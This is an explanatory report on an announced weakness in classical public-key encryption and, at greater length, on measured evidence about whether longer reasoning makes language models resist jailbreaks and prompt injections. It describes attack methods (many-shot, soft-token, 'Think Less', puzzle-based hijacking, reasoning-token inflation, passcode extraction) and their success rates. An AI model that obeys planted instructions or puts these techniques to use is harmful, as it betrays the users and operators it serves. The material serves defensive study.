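Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they found the weaknesses they announced on 5 December 2026. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves and resist quantum computers.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery two days before the announcement. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms "currently in use". Whitehouse had learned of it through classified channels. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it,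 which suggests that an attack is still expensive or difficult.

The companies have not named the algorithms, and they have not said how much computation an attack takes or whether longer keys would help. Whitehouse would not say whether an attack requires a quantum computer. Without these details, outsiders cannot work out how much of the margin is left. Users of RSA or elliptic curves have no basis for choosing a longer key, and the only advice available is to move to the new standards.

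The announcement was easy to confuse with research Anthropic had published on 30 November about a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the kind of mathematics behind several of the post-quantum standards. NCSC concluded that this earlier work did not threaten those standards (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Whitehouse said that the later discovery was "not in the same ballpark", and the companies said in a joint statement that the two were unrelated. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

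Organisations are moving at different speeds. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their own systems several years from now, but have brought that forward to the first half of 2027 and will replace their critical systems earlier. The US National Security Agency has urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move. Britain has kept its timetable, which calls for the highest-priority systems to change by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines are not optional.

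### Preparing for a sudden break

Lenstra and Verheul treat gradual and sudden progress differently. Their recommended RSA key sizes grow over time to cover steady improvement in factoring. They make no such allowance for symmetric ciphers, and assume that users will replace a cipher once someone finds an attack faster than exhaustive search. They warn that "off-the-chart" progress would invalidate their recommendations. At least one of them thought it irresponsible to rely on any system of the time for the long term unless users also gave all their keys, even the public ones, strong physical protection.

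Cryptographers try to find sudden breaks early by inviting people to attack a system before anyone depends on it. AES, SHA-3 and the post-quantum standards all came out of public competitions, which Bernstein (2020) says in *Cryptographic competitions* that many people consider the safest way to choose an algorithm. The attacks on SIKE and HAWK came while both were still candidates, so few users had to replace anything. Scrutiny can still come late or miss something. The idea behind SIKE had been public for 11 years when it broke, and the weaknesses announced in December are in systems already in use. Bernstein also recalls a NIST review that attributed the agency's decision to standardise Dual EC DRBG, a flawed random-number generator, to procedural failings.

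Language models make this scrutiny less work, but people still have to check the results. The HAWK attack was easy to verify because the researchers could run it against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the key. Nobody can run the attack on seven rounds of AES. Mythos Preview took about a week to produce it, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

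A second precaution is to avoid depending on a single mathematical problem. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real internet connections, but combined each SIKE key with one from an elliptic-curve system. An eavesdropper would have had to break both systems to read the traffic, so it was not exposed when researchers broke SIKE three years later. The drawback is that each connection needs two key exchanges instead of one. NIST used similar reasoning when it chose post-quantum algorithms based on different problems, including a backup for its main method of agreeing on keys.

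Replacement is the last resort, and it is slow unless an organisation has prepared for it. A system is cryptographically agile if engineers can change its algorithms without rebuilding everything around them. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats agility as part of the move to post-quantum cryptography and warns that the field is developing faster than people are used to. Preparation has already helped some users. According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything.

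Replacing the system does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. If the hospital needs ten years of secrecy and finishes moving to a new system at the end of 2030, the records it sends just before the change depend on the old system until the end of 2040. The hospital has to decide when to start moving before it knows when, or whether, the old system will fail.

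## What extra reasoning has been measured to buy

The closest thing to a measured *W*(*d*) for a language model is a set of charts that OpenAI published in January 2025. Zaremba and colleagues attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's first reasoning models, varying both the attacker's effort and the length of the models' reasoning. On tasks with one clearly correct answer, enough reasoning usually brought the attacks' success rate close to zero. When people attacked the models, the highest reasoning setting only doubled the number of attempts they needed. Later tests on other models have mostly found gains between nothing and a factor of five.

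### Arithmetic problems

Most of the charts are heat maps of how often the attack succeeded, with the model's reasoning compute on the horizontal axis and the attacker's effort on the vertical axis. The researchers increased the compute by requesting more reasoning, as a customer would. They did not train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

The simplest tasks were arithmetic problems with a marked passage that the model was supposed to ignore. The researchers used additions, multiplications and questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The attacker tried to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

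In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the passage with examples of problems answered in the desired wrong way, relying on the model's tendency to continue a pattern. The attacker's effort is measured by the length of the passage. Longer passages worked more often, but for any given passage length, the success rate tended to zero as the model's reasoning got longer. One passage had 22 examples that all ended in 42. The model's reasoning text included the pattern and 42 as a possible answer, but rejected that answer because the examples were inside the block the model had to ignore.

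The researchers also used a second language model as an automated attacker. It used a description of how each attempt had failed to write the next one, stopping at the first success or the 25th failure. Longer reasoning helped here too, but the chart is harder to interpret because its compute axis covers the whole series of attempts. If the axis shows the total, a series in which the attacks keep failing will use more compute just because it lasts longer, and this could explain some of the apparent benefit.

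Soft-token attacks are the most powerful of the three and require white-box access. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. The attacker adjusts these numbers directly to make the wrong answer more likely. With no limit on their length, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times their normal length, and adding more of them soon brought the success rate close to 100 per cent. Longer reasoning still helped in nearly all the tasks. But even when the researchers kept the vectors to a normal length, attacks that used enough of them still worked at the longest reasoning tested.

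An attack success rate "close to zero" is also a weaker result than it would be in cryptography. If an attack fails in all of 300 samples, its true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, which matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take millions of samples. The heat maps are good evidence that the success rate falls, but they cannot show how many bits of security the defender has where the measured rate is close to zero.

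### Why success can rise before it falls

When the attacker wanted the model to output the correct answer times seven, the many-shot attack failed at the lowest levels of compute. It worked more often as the model reasoned a little longer, then less often as it reasoned longer still. Zaremba and colleagues think this happens because the model needs some compute to do what the attacker wants. It can output 42 without any calculation, but it has to solve the problem before it can multiply the answer by seven.

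The attack's success rate is roughly the chance that the model follows the attacker multiplied by the chance that it can carry out the attacker's task. Suppose the task is a multiplication problem. With very little reasoning, the model might follow the attacker 90 per cent of the time but get the answer right only 20 per cent of the time, so the attack would succeed in 18 per cent of cases. With moderate reasoning, the figures might be 60 and 90 per cent, so it would succeed in 54 per cent. With long reasoning, the model might always get the answer right but follow the attacker only 5 per cent of the time, so it would succeed in 5 per cent.

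A defender who tested only the first two settings would conclude that reasoning makes the model less secure, and one who tested only the last two would conclude the opposite. The position of the peak depends on how hard the attacker's task is. Real attackers often want an agent to complete several steps, such as finding a file and sending it somewhere, which is more like multiplying by seven than writing 42.

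### Web pages and images

OpenAI's web-page test is closer to how agents are used. The model received a factual question and a page containing the answer, where an attacker had planted instructions to reply "COMPROMISED" instead. Planting more instructions made the attack more effective. With more reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings, and it approached zero when the model read a series of web results with the instructions only in the last one. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who runs a browsing agent, but the attack was easy to recognise because the requested reply had nothing to do with the user's question. A careful attacker would make the planted instruction look like part of the task.

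*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) tests the same agents against prompt injection with thinking off and on, and measures how much of the variation in outcomes is already settled by the time an agent has read the planted instruction. Switching thinking on lowered this share by 0.24, with an uncertainty range of 0.09 to 0.46, which suggests that part of the decision moves into the reasoning. A model that notices the attack may still comply. Most of the runs that complied had discussed the injection early in their reasoning, as had nearly half of those that resisted. Deciding later gives the model another chance to reject the instruction, but further reasoning can also lead it to comply.

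Longer reasoning helped much less with images. Attack-Bard is a set of 200 photographs with small pixel changes made to cause Google's Bard chatbot to misidentify what they show. When OpenAI tested an image-reading version of o1 on this set, the attack success rate fell only from 46 per cent with the least compute to 39 per cent with the most, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs rose by a similar amount, from roughly 88 to 93 per cent, so the model may just have become slightly better at recognising objects in any picture, altered or not. The gain was small even though the altered images, which date from 2023, had not been adapted to o1.

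Zaremba and colleagues also tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 forbidden requests and scored each model on the worst tenth of its answers to each request. The scores improved almost steadily with compute. But an automated attacker that could reword the requests freely still succeeded within a few attempts at every compute level, often by finding a version that broke no clear rule.

### Forty human attackers

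In OpenAI's most useful test for a security budget, 40 experienced people tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning. They did not know which level they were attacking, the levels came in random order, and different people worked on different batches. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each level, which reviewers checked for variety and severity. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels, so they tested every level with 80 prompts that had worked at another level.

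| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred prompts that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The increase from 11.0 to 22.6 attempts is a factor of about 2.05, so the highest level added about one bit of security compared with the lowest. The success rate of transferred prompts fell by a factor of 1.9, which is also nearly one bit. If each attempt took five minutes, an attacker would need just under two hours at the highest level instead of just under one.

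Even this one bit is uncertain, because each average comes from only 20 successes. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.9 bits. The people were also learning as they went, which probably makes the uncertainty larger. The number of attempts hardly changed between levels 2 and 4, so there is no obvious curve to extend to a sixth level.

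OpenAI did not publish how much compute each level used, which is the biggest obstacle to using these results. The charts have a logarithmic compute axis with no numbers, and the human test has only the labels 1 to 5. If level 5 used twice as much compute as level 1, one doubling added one bit's worth of extra attempts. If it used 64 times as much, each doubling added about a sixth of a bit. A company therefore could not work out how much reasoning it would need for a second bit, or what that would cost.

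### Training that makes extra compute more useful

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* tries to explain why reasoning helped so little on the attacked images. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule to an attacked input only if the model still understands it. When an attacker alters an image so that the model sees something else, longer reasoning starts from a mistaken description and may only elaborate on it.

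The researchers propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra compute helps more when the model's training data resembles the components of the attacked input. It implies that training a model on attacked examples, called adversarial training, should make the model more robust to begin with and also increase the benefit of extra compute.

The experiment used three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images: one with no adversarial training, one with a little, and one with a lot. The attacker had the models' weights and used them to adjust an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as that a football was a cube. The measure of robustness was the number of steps the attacker needed.

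These models do not produce long reasoning, so the researchers increased the compute by making the prompt longer. They added an instruction to trust a written description over the picture if the two disagreed, then a correct description of the object, repeated up to five times. The table shows the average number of steps over 12 attacks in which the attacker could change each colour value by up to 64 out of 255.

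| Adversarial training | No instruction | Description once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

The model with heavy adversarial training gained by far the most, as the hypothesis predicts. Faint noise fooled the model without adversarial training, but the attacker had to make the football look visibly more like a cube to fool the heavily trained one. When the researchers cut the change allowed per pixel to a quarter, the lightly trained model also benefited, and its average rose from 18.8 steps to 27.2. The heavily trained model withstood all 100 steps the attacker was allowed.

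This shows that a defence at inference time can help even against an attacker with full access to the weights. It is weaker evidence for the value of extra compute. In the heavily trained model, adding the instruction and description once doubled the number of steps, a gain of one bit. Repeating the description another four times added only about 0.3 bits, and each average step count has a standard error of eight to ten. The instruction also gave the model the right answer, which a defender would not usually know. Running 63 steps of this kind takes very little computation.

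The researchers then returned to Attack-Bard and had each model pick the object from 30 options, either immediately or after writing up to 500 tokens of reasoning. On the attacked images, reasoning improved accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for LLaVA without adversarial training, 9.5 with light training and 11 with heavy training. Only the last two gains met the researchers' test for statistical significance. With 200 images, the gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 more correct answers, and a difference of six to nine images is weak evidence that adversarial training made the reasoning more useful.

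InternVL 3.5, a larger model trained to reason at length, provides better evidence. Using budget forcing to extend its reasoning to thousands of tokens gave little protection at first, but substantial protection after the researchers briefly retrained the part of the model that processes images. One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The original model mentioned the snout four times, described it as absent, and gave the wrong answer. The retrained model mentioned it 28 times in 2,048 tokens of reasoning.

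If the hypothesis is right, the security gained from a given amount of extra reasoning depends on how closely the attack resembles something in the model's training, so a defender would have to measure it again for each new kind of attack. This would also weaken the appeal of OpenAI's approach, which was that nobody had to anticipate the attack. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy in ordinary use. With reasoning, the heavily trained LLaVA correctly identified 72.5 per cent of the unaltered photographs, compared with 82 per cent for the version without adversarial training.

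### The same model with thinking on and off

The best way to isolate the effect of reasoning in newer models is to attack the same model with its thinking on and off. Anthropic publishes some such comparisons in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The tests use Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, to attempt prompt injections against coding agents. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios.

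In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that thinking reduced the attack success rate against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, from 17.44 to 7.03 per cent. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt fell from 38 to 23. Gray Swan later trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Claude Sonnet 5, it succeeded in 40.30 per cent of attempts without thinking and 19.47 per cent with it, according to Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1. Thinking thus reduced the success rates against the two models by factors of about 2.5 and 2.1, or a little over one bit each, much like the result with human attackers. But thinking does not always help, and the stronger attacker did better against Opus 5 when its thinking was on.

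The attacker's training affected the success rate far more than the model's thinking did. Against Sonnet 5 with thinking on, the older attacker succeeded in only 0.3 per cent of attempts, and the stronger attacker's rate was about 65 times as high. A budget based on the older test would have overestimated the security margin by six bits, while thinking added one bit.

A defender could also spend the money on probes instead of thinking. Anthropic runs probes that inspect what an agent has read and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In the July test, they reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 without thinking from 17.44 to 4.11 per cent, a bigger improvement than thinking achieved. Using both reduced it to 2.09 per cent. When the stronger attacker targeted Sonnet 5, thinking helped more than the probes, which alone reduced the rate only from 40.30 to 37.51 per cent.

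Even a simple comparison between thinking on and thinking off can go wrong. Gray Swan found that many of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because a new default turned it on unless the tester specified otherwise. The error affected the Claude 5 models in previous system cards, including the July one, but not Opus 4.8. The comparison is impossible for Fable 5.1 because customers cannot turn its thinking off. The comparison also covers only two settings, with no count of the tokens used in either, so it cannot show the shape of the curve relating robustness to inference compute.

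Reasoning has protected realistic agents less against human attackers than it did against Shade in these two cases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made a negligible difference to the robustness of OpenAI's o3-mini. The organisers call the evidence on inference compute "inconclusive".

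This fits the conditions that Zaremba and colleagues set for their result: the model can separate instructions from data, a rule covers the case, and the model knows the rule. Extra reasoning then helps it apply the rule to unfamiliar input. OpenAI's arithmetic problems met these conditions by design, because the prompt marked the attacker's text and included instructions for handling it. In the competition, attackers could disguise their text as new system instructions or claim that a new session had begun, and the agent had to work out which text had authority. The organisers similarly suggest that more computation will not improve robustness unless the reasoning is directed at the vulnerabilities.

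### Comparisons between models

The largest gain attributed to thinking comes from comparing two models that also differ in other ways. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, tested ten models on 100 harmful requests each, using an automated attacker that runs several conversations at once and drops the less promising ones. The attacker succeeded on 97 per cent of the requests to Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 42 per cent of those to Kimi K2 Thinking. Its conversations averaged 1.6 turns per request with Kimi K2 and 17.2 with Kimi K2 Thinking.

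The query counts give a rough estimate of the attacker's work. The attacker averaged about 13 queries per success against Kimi K2 (1,269 queries for 97 successes) and about 67 against Kimi K2 Thinking (2,804 queries for 42 successes). That is about five times as much work, a gain of a little over two bits. The attacks still cost little. The whole study used about $2,400 of computing and produced 839 successful jailbreaks, at less than $3 each on average.

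Moonshot released the pair as separate models, and the additional training that taught Kimi K2 Thinking to reason may also have changed how readily it refuses. Young treats them as one model in two modes and attributes the whole difference to thinking. The results are also somewhat uncertain because the language model that wrote the attacks also judged whether they had worked. A second, independent model gave the same verdict in 79 per cent of a sample of conversations.

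In the same study, the label "reasoning" predicted little by itself. Cogito 2.1, which Young also lists as a reasoning model, complied with 96 per cent of the requests. In the agent competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro has built-in reasoning and the other Gemini models tested did not, yet it was not proportionately more robust. Partly from this result, the organisers concluded that robustness correlates only to a limited extent with inference compute. A correlation across models could be weak even if reasoning helped every model, because differences in safety training might hide the effect. The small gains within Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini are therefore stronger evidence of how much reasoning helps.

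Most published figures for the newest models come from tests that keep thinking on and vary the number of attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark of planted instructions that had worked well against several models, Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeds against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 per cent of cases with one attempt and 1.0 per cent with 15. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company in that comparison, the rate at 15 attempts is 9.2 per cent. VentureBeat reports much higher rates for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface with thinking on: 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. Long reasoning therefore does not guarantee a low success rate for attackers, but these figures do not show how much worse the models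 would do without it.

Robustness has sometimes improved much more from one model version to the next than it does from turning on thinking in any one version. With thinking on, the older Shade attacker's success rate in coding fell from 7.03 per cent against Opus 4.8 to 0.56 per cent against Opus 5, a factor of about 13. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Better training may explain much of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Some of it may come from the test itself, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on earlier models and it had no chance to adapt to Opus 5.

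## When longer reasoning does not help or does harm

Extra reasoning protects a model best when a clear rule covers the case and the model uses its tokens to apply it. Attackers can look for loopholes in the rule or interfere with the reasoning. In several tests from 2026, attacks succeeded more often when the model reasoned for longer.

### Loopholes in the rules

Suppose someone wants to break into a neighbour's shed. A model should refuse to help with a burglary, but they can instead ask how padlocks work, as a hobbyist might, and learn much of what they need. Longer reasoning would not help the model here, because nothing in the question distinguishes the burglar from the hobbyist.

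The automated attacker that Zaremba and colleagues used could succeed at every level of compute because it could reword a request to remove its malicious purpose, which was usually among the first things it tried. The scoring software compared the answers with the original request, so useful information counted as a success even if the reworded question broke no rule.

In a related test, the researchers rephrased the requests as questions about the past, such as how people used to plagiarise academic work. A many-shot attack then succeeded up to 25 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for the original wording, and more compute did not seem to help. The researchers read the answers and concluded that the task was ambiguous. The scoring model had counted a general description of plagiarism as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in it.

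They compare a safety policy to the law and the model to a judge. More time can help a judge apply a clear law to an unusual case, but it cannot close a loophole in the law. Their study tests only the model, not the policy, and they attribute the attacker's success to a mismatch between the scoring and the model's policies.

That is a fair defence of the model, but it does little to help a company that wants to keep the information from people who would misuse it. The easiest attack is to reword the question, and longer reasoning does not increase the number of rewordings an attacker needs. Cryptographers avoid this problem by defining exactly what counts as a break before they estimate how much work one takes.

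### Refusals settled before the reasoning starts

Wu and colleagues put 450 harmful requests to open-weight models and found that refusal rates barely changed with the reasoning budget, even though the requests were not disguised. Qwen3-8B refused about 70 per cent at every budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The researchers suggest that ambiguity may be the reason here too.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) gives evidence for a different explanation, that the outcome is largely settled before the model writes any reasoning. For four open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a simple classifier used only the model's activations at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its balanced accuracy was between 76 and 88 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

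They also cut the reasoning off at different points and generated eight final answers from each point. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the eight answers nearly always agreed. The reasoning often contained passages that seemed to weigh refusing against complying, but about three-quarters of these came when the outcome was already almost certain.

An early decision can still be a good one, since many requests are obviously harmful or obviously harmless. But switching thinking on did not make any of the four models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It changed the usual outcome for at most 30 per cent of prompts. Three models complied more with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Forcing the models to reason beyond their natural stopping point did not change this. Doubling the length of such a model's reasoning mostly adds text after the decision.

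### Attacks that cut the reasoning short

If a model is more vulnerable when it reasons less, an attacker can try to make it reason less, which Zaremba and colleagues call a "Think Less" attack. They started with a many-shot attack with 64 examples, enough to defeat the models at low compute, and added a prompt that human testers had found. The prompt greatly reduced the compute that o1-mini used and made the attack much more successful. The larger o1-preview resisted it better, though the researchers warn that a different prompt might work.

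The researchers reply that a defender can detect this attack with a monitor that flags any answer produced after unusually little reasoning. The operator of a hosted model could also rerun the flagged requests with a minimum amount of reasoning enforced. Both measures depend on knowing how much reasoning is normal for a request, which is easier for a stream of similar tasks than for a general chatbot, where many harmless questions need hardly any. The researchers also checked whether their other attacks worked by shortening the reasoning. In most cases its length hardly changed, and in some it increased.

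Reasoning can also stay short when the customer has asked for more. *Safety Paradox* (2026) tests a single-message jailbreak on several models at different effort settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used only about 120 reasoning tokens at every setting, and the attack succeeded between 93.7 and 96.2 per cent of the time. The results do not show whether the attack kept the reasoning short or the model would have reasoned briefly anyway. Either way, raising the effort setting gave the defender almost no extra reasoning against this attack.

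### Reasoning about the wrong thing

Unusually long reasoning can also be a bad sign. At each requested level of compute, Zaremba and colleagues compared the runs in the top 5 per cent of actual compute with those near the median. Attacks succeeded more often in the longest runs at every level except the lowest. They think the model got stuck in unproductive loops, which they call "nerd sniping".

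The extra reasoning may not have caused the failures, since a confusing attack may both prolong the reasoning and be more likely to work. Either way, a defender cannot treat a long run as a safe one, because an average gain in robustness is a poor predictor of what happens in an individual run.

An attacker can also prolong the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak that gives the model a long, harmless puzzle to solve before the forbidden request. On 100 test requests, it succeeded 99 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94 per cent against Claude 4 Sonnet. The best of three earlier attacks on reasoning models reached 69 and 22 per cent.

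Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what they call refusal dilution. In Qwen3-14B, they found a pattern in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses. Removing the pattern raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11 to 91 per cent, and adding it made the model refuse nearly all harmless ones. They then gave the model the same puzzle each time, but cut its reasoning about the puzzle to lengths between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the pattern weakened for harmful requests but changed little for harmless ones. The model's attention also shifted from the harmful words towards the puzzle.

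Because the puzzle stayed the same, this is better evidence that length matters than the comparison of long and median runs. But it concerns reasoning about something irrelevant, so it is little evidence about a model that spends its tokens deciding whether to comply. *RAPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about safety, supports distinguishing between the two kinds of reasoning. It found that safety made up a larger share of models' reasoning in refusals than in successful jailbreaks. That share fell as the attacks became more complex, even though the models then needed more safety reasoning.

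The defender's effort setting gave little protection against the puzzle attack. On a sample of 50 requests to GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 36 times at minimal effort, 38 at low and 34 at high. These differences are small enough to be chance. In the security budget, the defender is supposed to choose *d*, but here the attacker decides how long the model reasons and what most of the reasoning is about.

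### Higher effort, more successful attacks

In results from 2026, raising the reasoning effort can greatly improve or greatly reduce robustness, depending on the model. *Safety Paradox* reports the widest range, all for the same single-message jailbreak.

| Model | Success rate with less reasoning | Success rate with more reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.7% (none) | 0.2% (3,843 tokens) |
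| Gemma 4 26B | 98.8% (none) | 76.3% (over 1,600 tokens) |
| GPT-5 | 33.7% (595 tokens) | about 51.5% (3,825 tokens) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 43.5% (none) | 95.2% (over 2,400 tokens) |

The fall for GPT-OSS-20B is almost 500-fold, or about nine bits, far more than thinking added in Anthropic's comparisons. *Safety Paradox* attributes it to deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains models to recall the relevant safety rules and reason about them before answering. That fits the idea that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. But the attack was the same at every setting, so nobody knows how much of the nine bits would remain against an attacker who adapted to long reasoning. GPT-5 had the same training but still did worse at medium and high effort than at low.

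The training also doesn't explain why thinking made Qwen so much more vulnerable. A model may need some reasoning to follow a complicated jailbreak, just as o1-mini needed some compute before it could multiply its answer by seven. If so, the attack success rate against Qwen might fall again with still more reasoning, but two settings are too few to tell.

Prompt injection results are mixed even within one family of models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a Gray Swan test of agents that use tools. With 100 attempts, an attacker succeeded in 14.8 per cent of cases when the model's thinking was off and 21.7 per cent when it was on. Anthropic did not see this reversal in its other injection tests of Opus 4.6, and could not investigate it because it had no access to the test scenarios. The test had only 19 scenarios, so the difference amounts to little more than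 one scenario.

Results for an older model in the same card are harder to attribute to chance. Turning thinking on lowered Shade's success rate per attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 31.6 to 18.3 per cent when the model was coding, but raised it from 19.0 to 41.8 per cent when the model operated a computer through the graphical interface.

False information can have a similar effect. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) tests whether models still answer medical questions correctly when the prompt includes an authoritative-sounding falsehood. Moving Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to medium reasoning raised its accuracy on ordinary questions from 71.0 to 77.6 per cent, but also raised the success rate of the misleading material from 37.5 to 54.0 per cent. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, more reasoning lowered that rate by about three percentage points.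 A developer who tested the Gemini model only on ordinary questions would have missed the increase.

Two tests from September 2026 are more favourable to reasoning. In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents shop in an environment that steers them away from the best purchase. GPT-5.6-Sol made the best purchase 51.7 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0 per cent at high. The older GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7 per cent at low effort to 50.0 at medium, then stayed level at high. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trains a language model to write prompt injections and uses it to attack GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker's success rate per attempt fell only from 19.4 per cent at low effort to 17.6 at high, and in one of the three groups of tasks it was highest at high effort. The researchers did not retrain the attacker for each effort setting, and doing so might remove even this small gain.

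### When attackers can read the reasoning

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, and some commercial services display their models' reasoning. Wu and colleagues studied the consequences of visible reasoning in 12 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters.

The researchers first judged only the final answers. Each of 500 prompt injections hid an unrelated instruction in a passage of data, such as a paragraph on American financial law that ended with a question about what books are made of. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of these instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 to 75 per cent. In a second test, the researchers used hostile messages to try to extract a secret passcode from the model's instructions, and the share it resisted rose from about 60 to 80 per cent. They attribute the gains mainly to their prompts,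 which explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data or reveal secrets.

When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning text instead of the answer, the results reversed, and robustness fell as reasoning grew longer. They call this an inverse scaling law. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90 per cent at 100 tokens to below 20 per cent at 16,000. Its robustness fell by roughly 60 per cent in the passcode test, and the models' robustness on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 per cent.

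The reason is that every extra token is another chance to write something the attacker wants. Suppose each token has a small probability p of doing so. The probability that one token is safe is 1 − p, and the probability that L tokens in a row are safe is (1 − p)^L. The probability of at least one unsafe token is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is 0.0001, the probability of a leak is about 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. If the risk varies from token to token but never falls below p, the formula gives the minimum probability. The probability cannot fall as the chain gets longer, because later tokens do not erase a passcode that the attacker has already read.

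However, a constant risk describes the harmful requests poorly. If 1 per cent of the reasoning chains had been unsafe at 100 tokens, the formula would predict 80 per cent at 16,000, a much larger change than Wu and colleagues measured. The risk probably depends heavily on the request, so that some chains become unsafe early and others never do.

Wu and colleagues caution that unsafe text in the reasoning is not always a practical problem. Someone who plants an instruction usually wants the model to act on it, so a model that discusses the instruction and then ignores it does little harm. A passcode, by contrast, is no longer secret once it appears anywhere the attacker can read. Dangerous advice in the reasoning is also as usable as it would be in the answer, even if the model then refuses.

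Hiding the reasoning removes only part of the risk. Some models can call outside tools, such as search or email, while they are still reasoning, and a call takes effect regardless of the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open-weight models that they could make such calls. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every injected call with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87 per cent with 8,000. Attackers may also get a model to repeat its hidden reasoning. Participants in a Gray Swan competition did this with both o1-preview and o1-mini, succeeding at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

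The attacks in these experiments were simple, and the researchers expect attacks aimed specifically at the reasoning to do more damage. They also tested only longer reasoning chains, and they leave open whether it would be safer to spend the compute on several separate chains and take a vote.

### Running up the defender's bill

Some attackers want the model to answer correctly but reason for far longer than it needs to. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, planted puzzles in material that models read while answering a user's question. The models worked on the puzzles in their reasoning and still gave the right answer, so the user had no reason to suspect anything. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the puzzles increased the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 times. Puzzles planted in code and documentation increased it by up to 17 times for coding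 agents.

The company that runs the application usually pays for these tokens, while its users pay a flat subscription or nothing. Kumar and colleagues quote $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro. At that price, 1,000 reasoning tokens cost 27 cents, and 46 times as many would cost more than $12. Once an attacker has planted the puzzle, companies pay for the extra tokens every time their applications read the page.

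*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists other ways to do this, including hidden triggers that an attacker puts into a model during training and altered inputs that stop the reasoning from ending normally. Kumar and colleagues found that existing defences against their attack mostly failed or made the model worse at its task. Newer models were more exposed, using up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as earlier ones.

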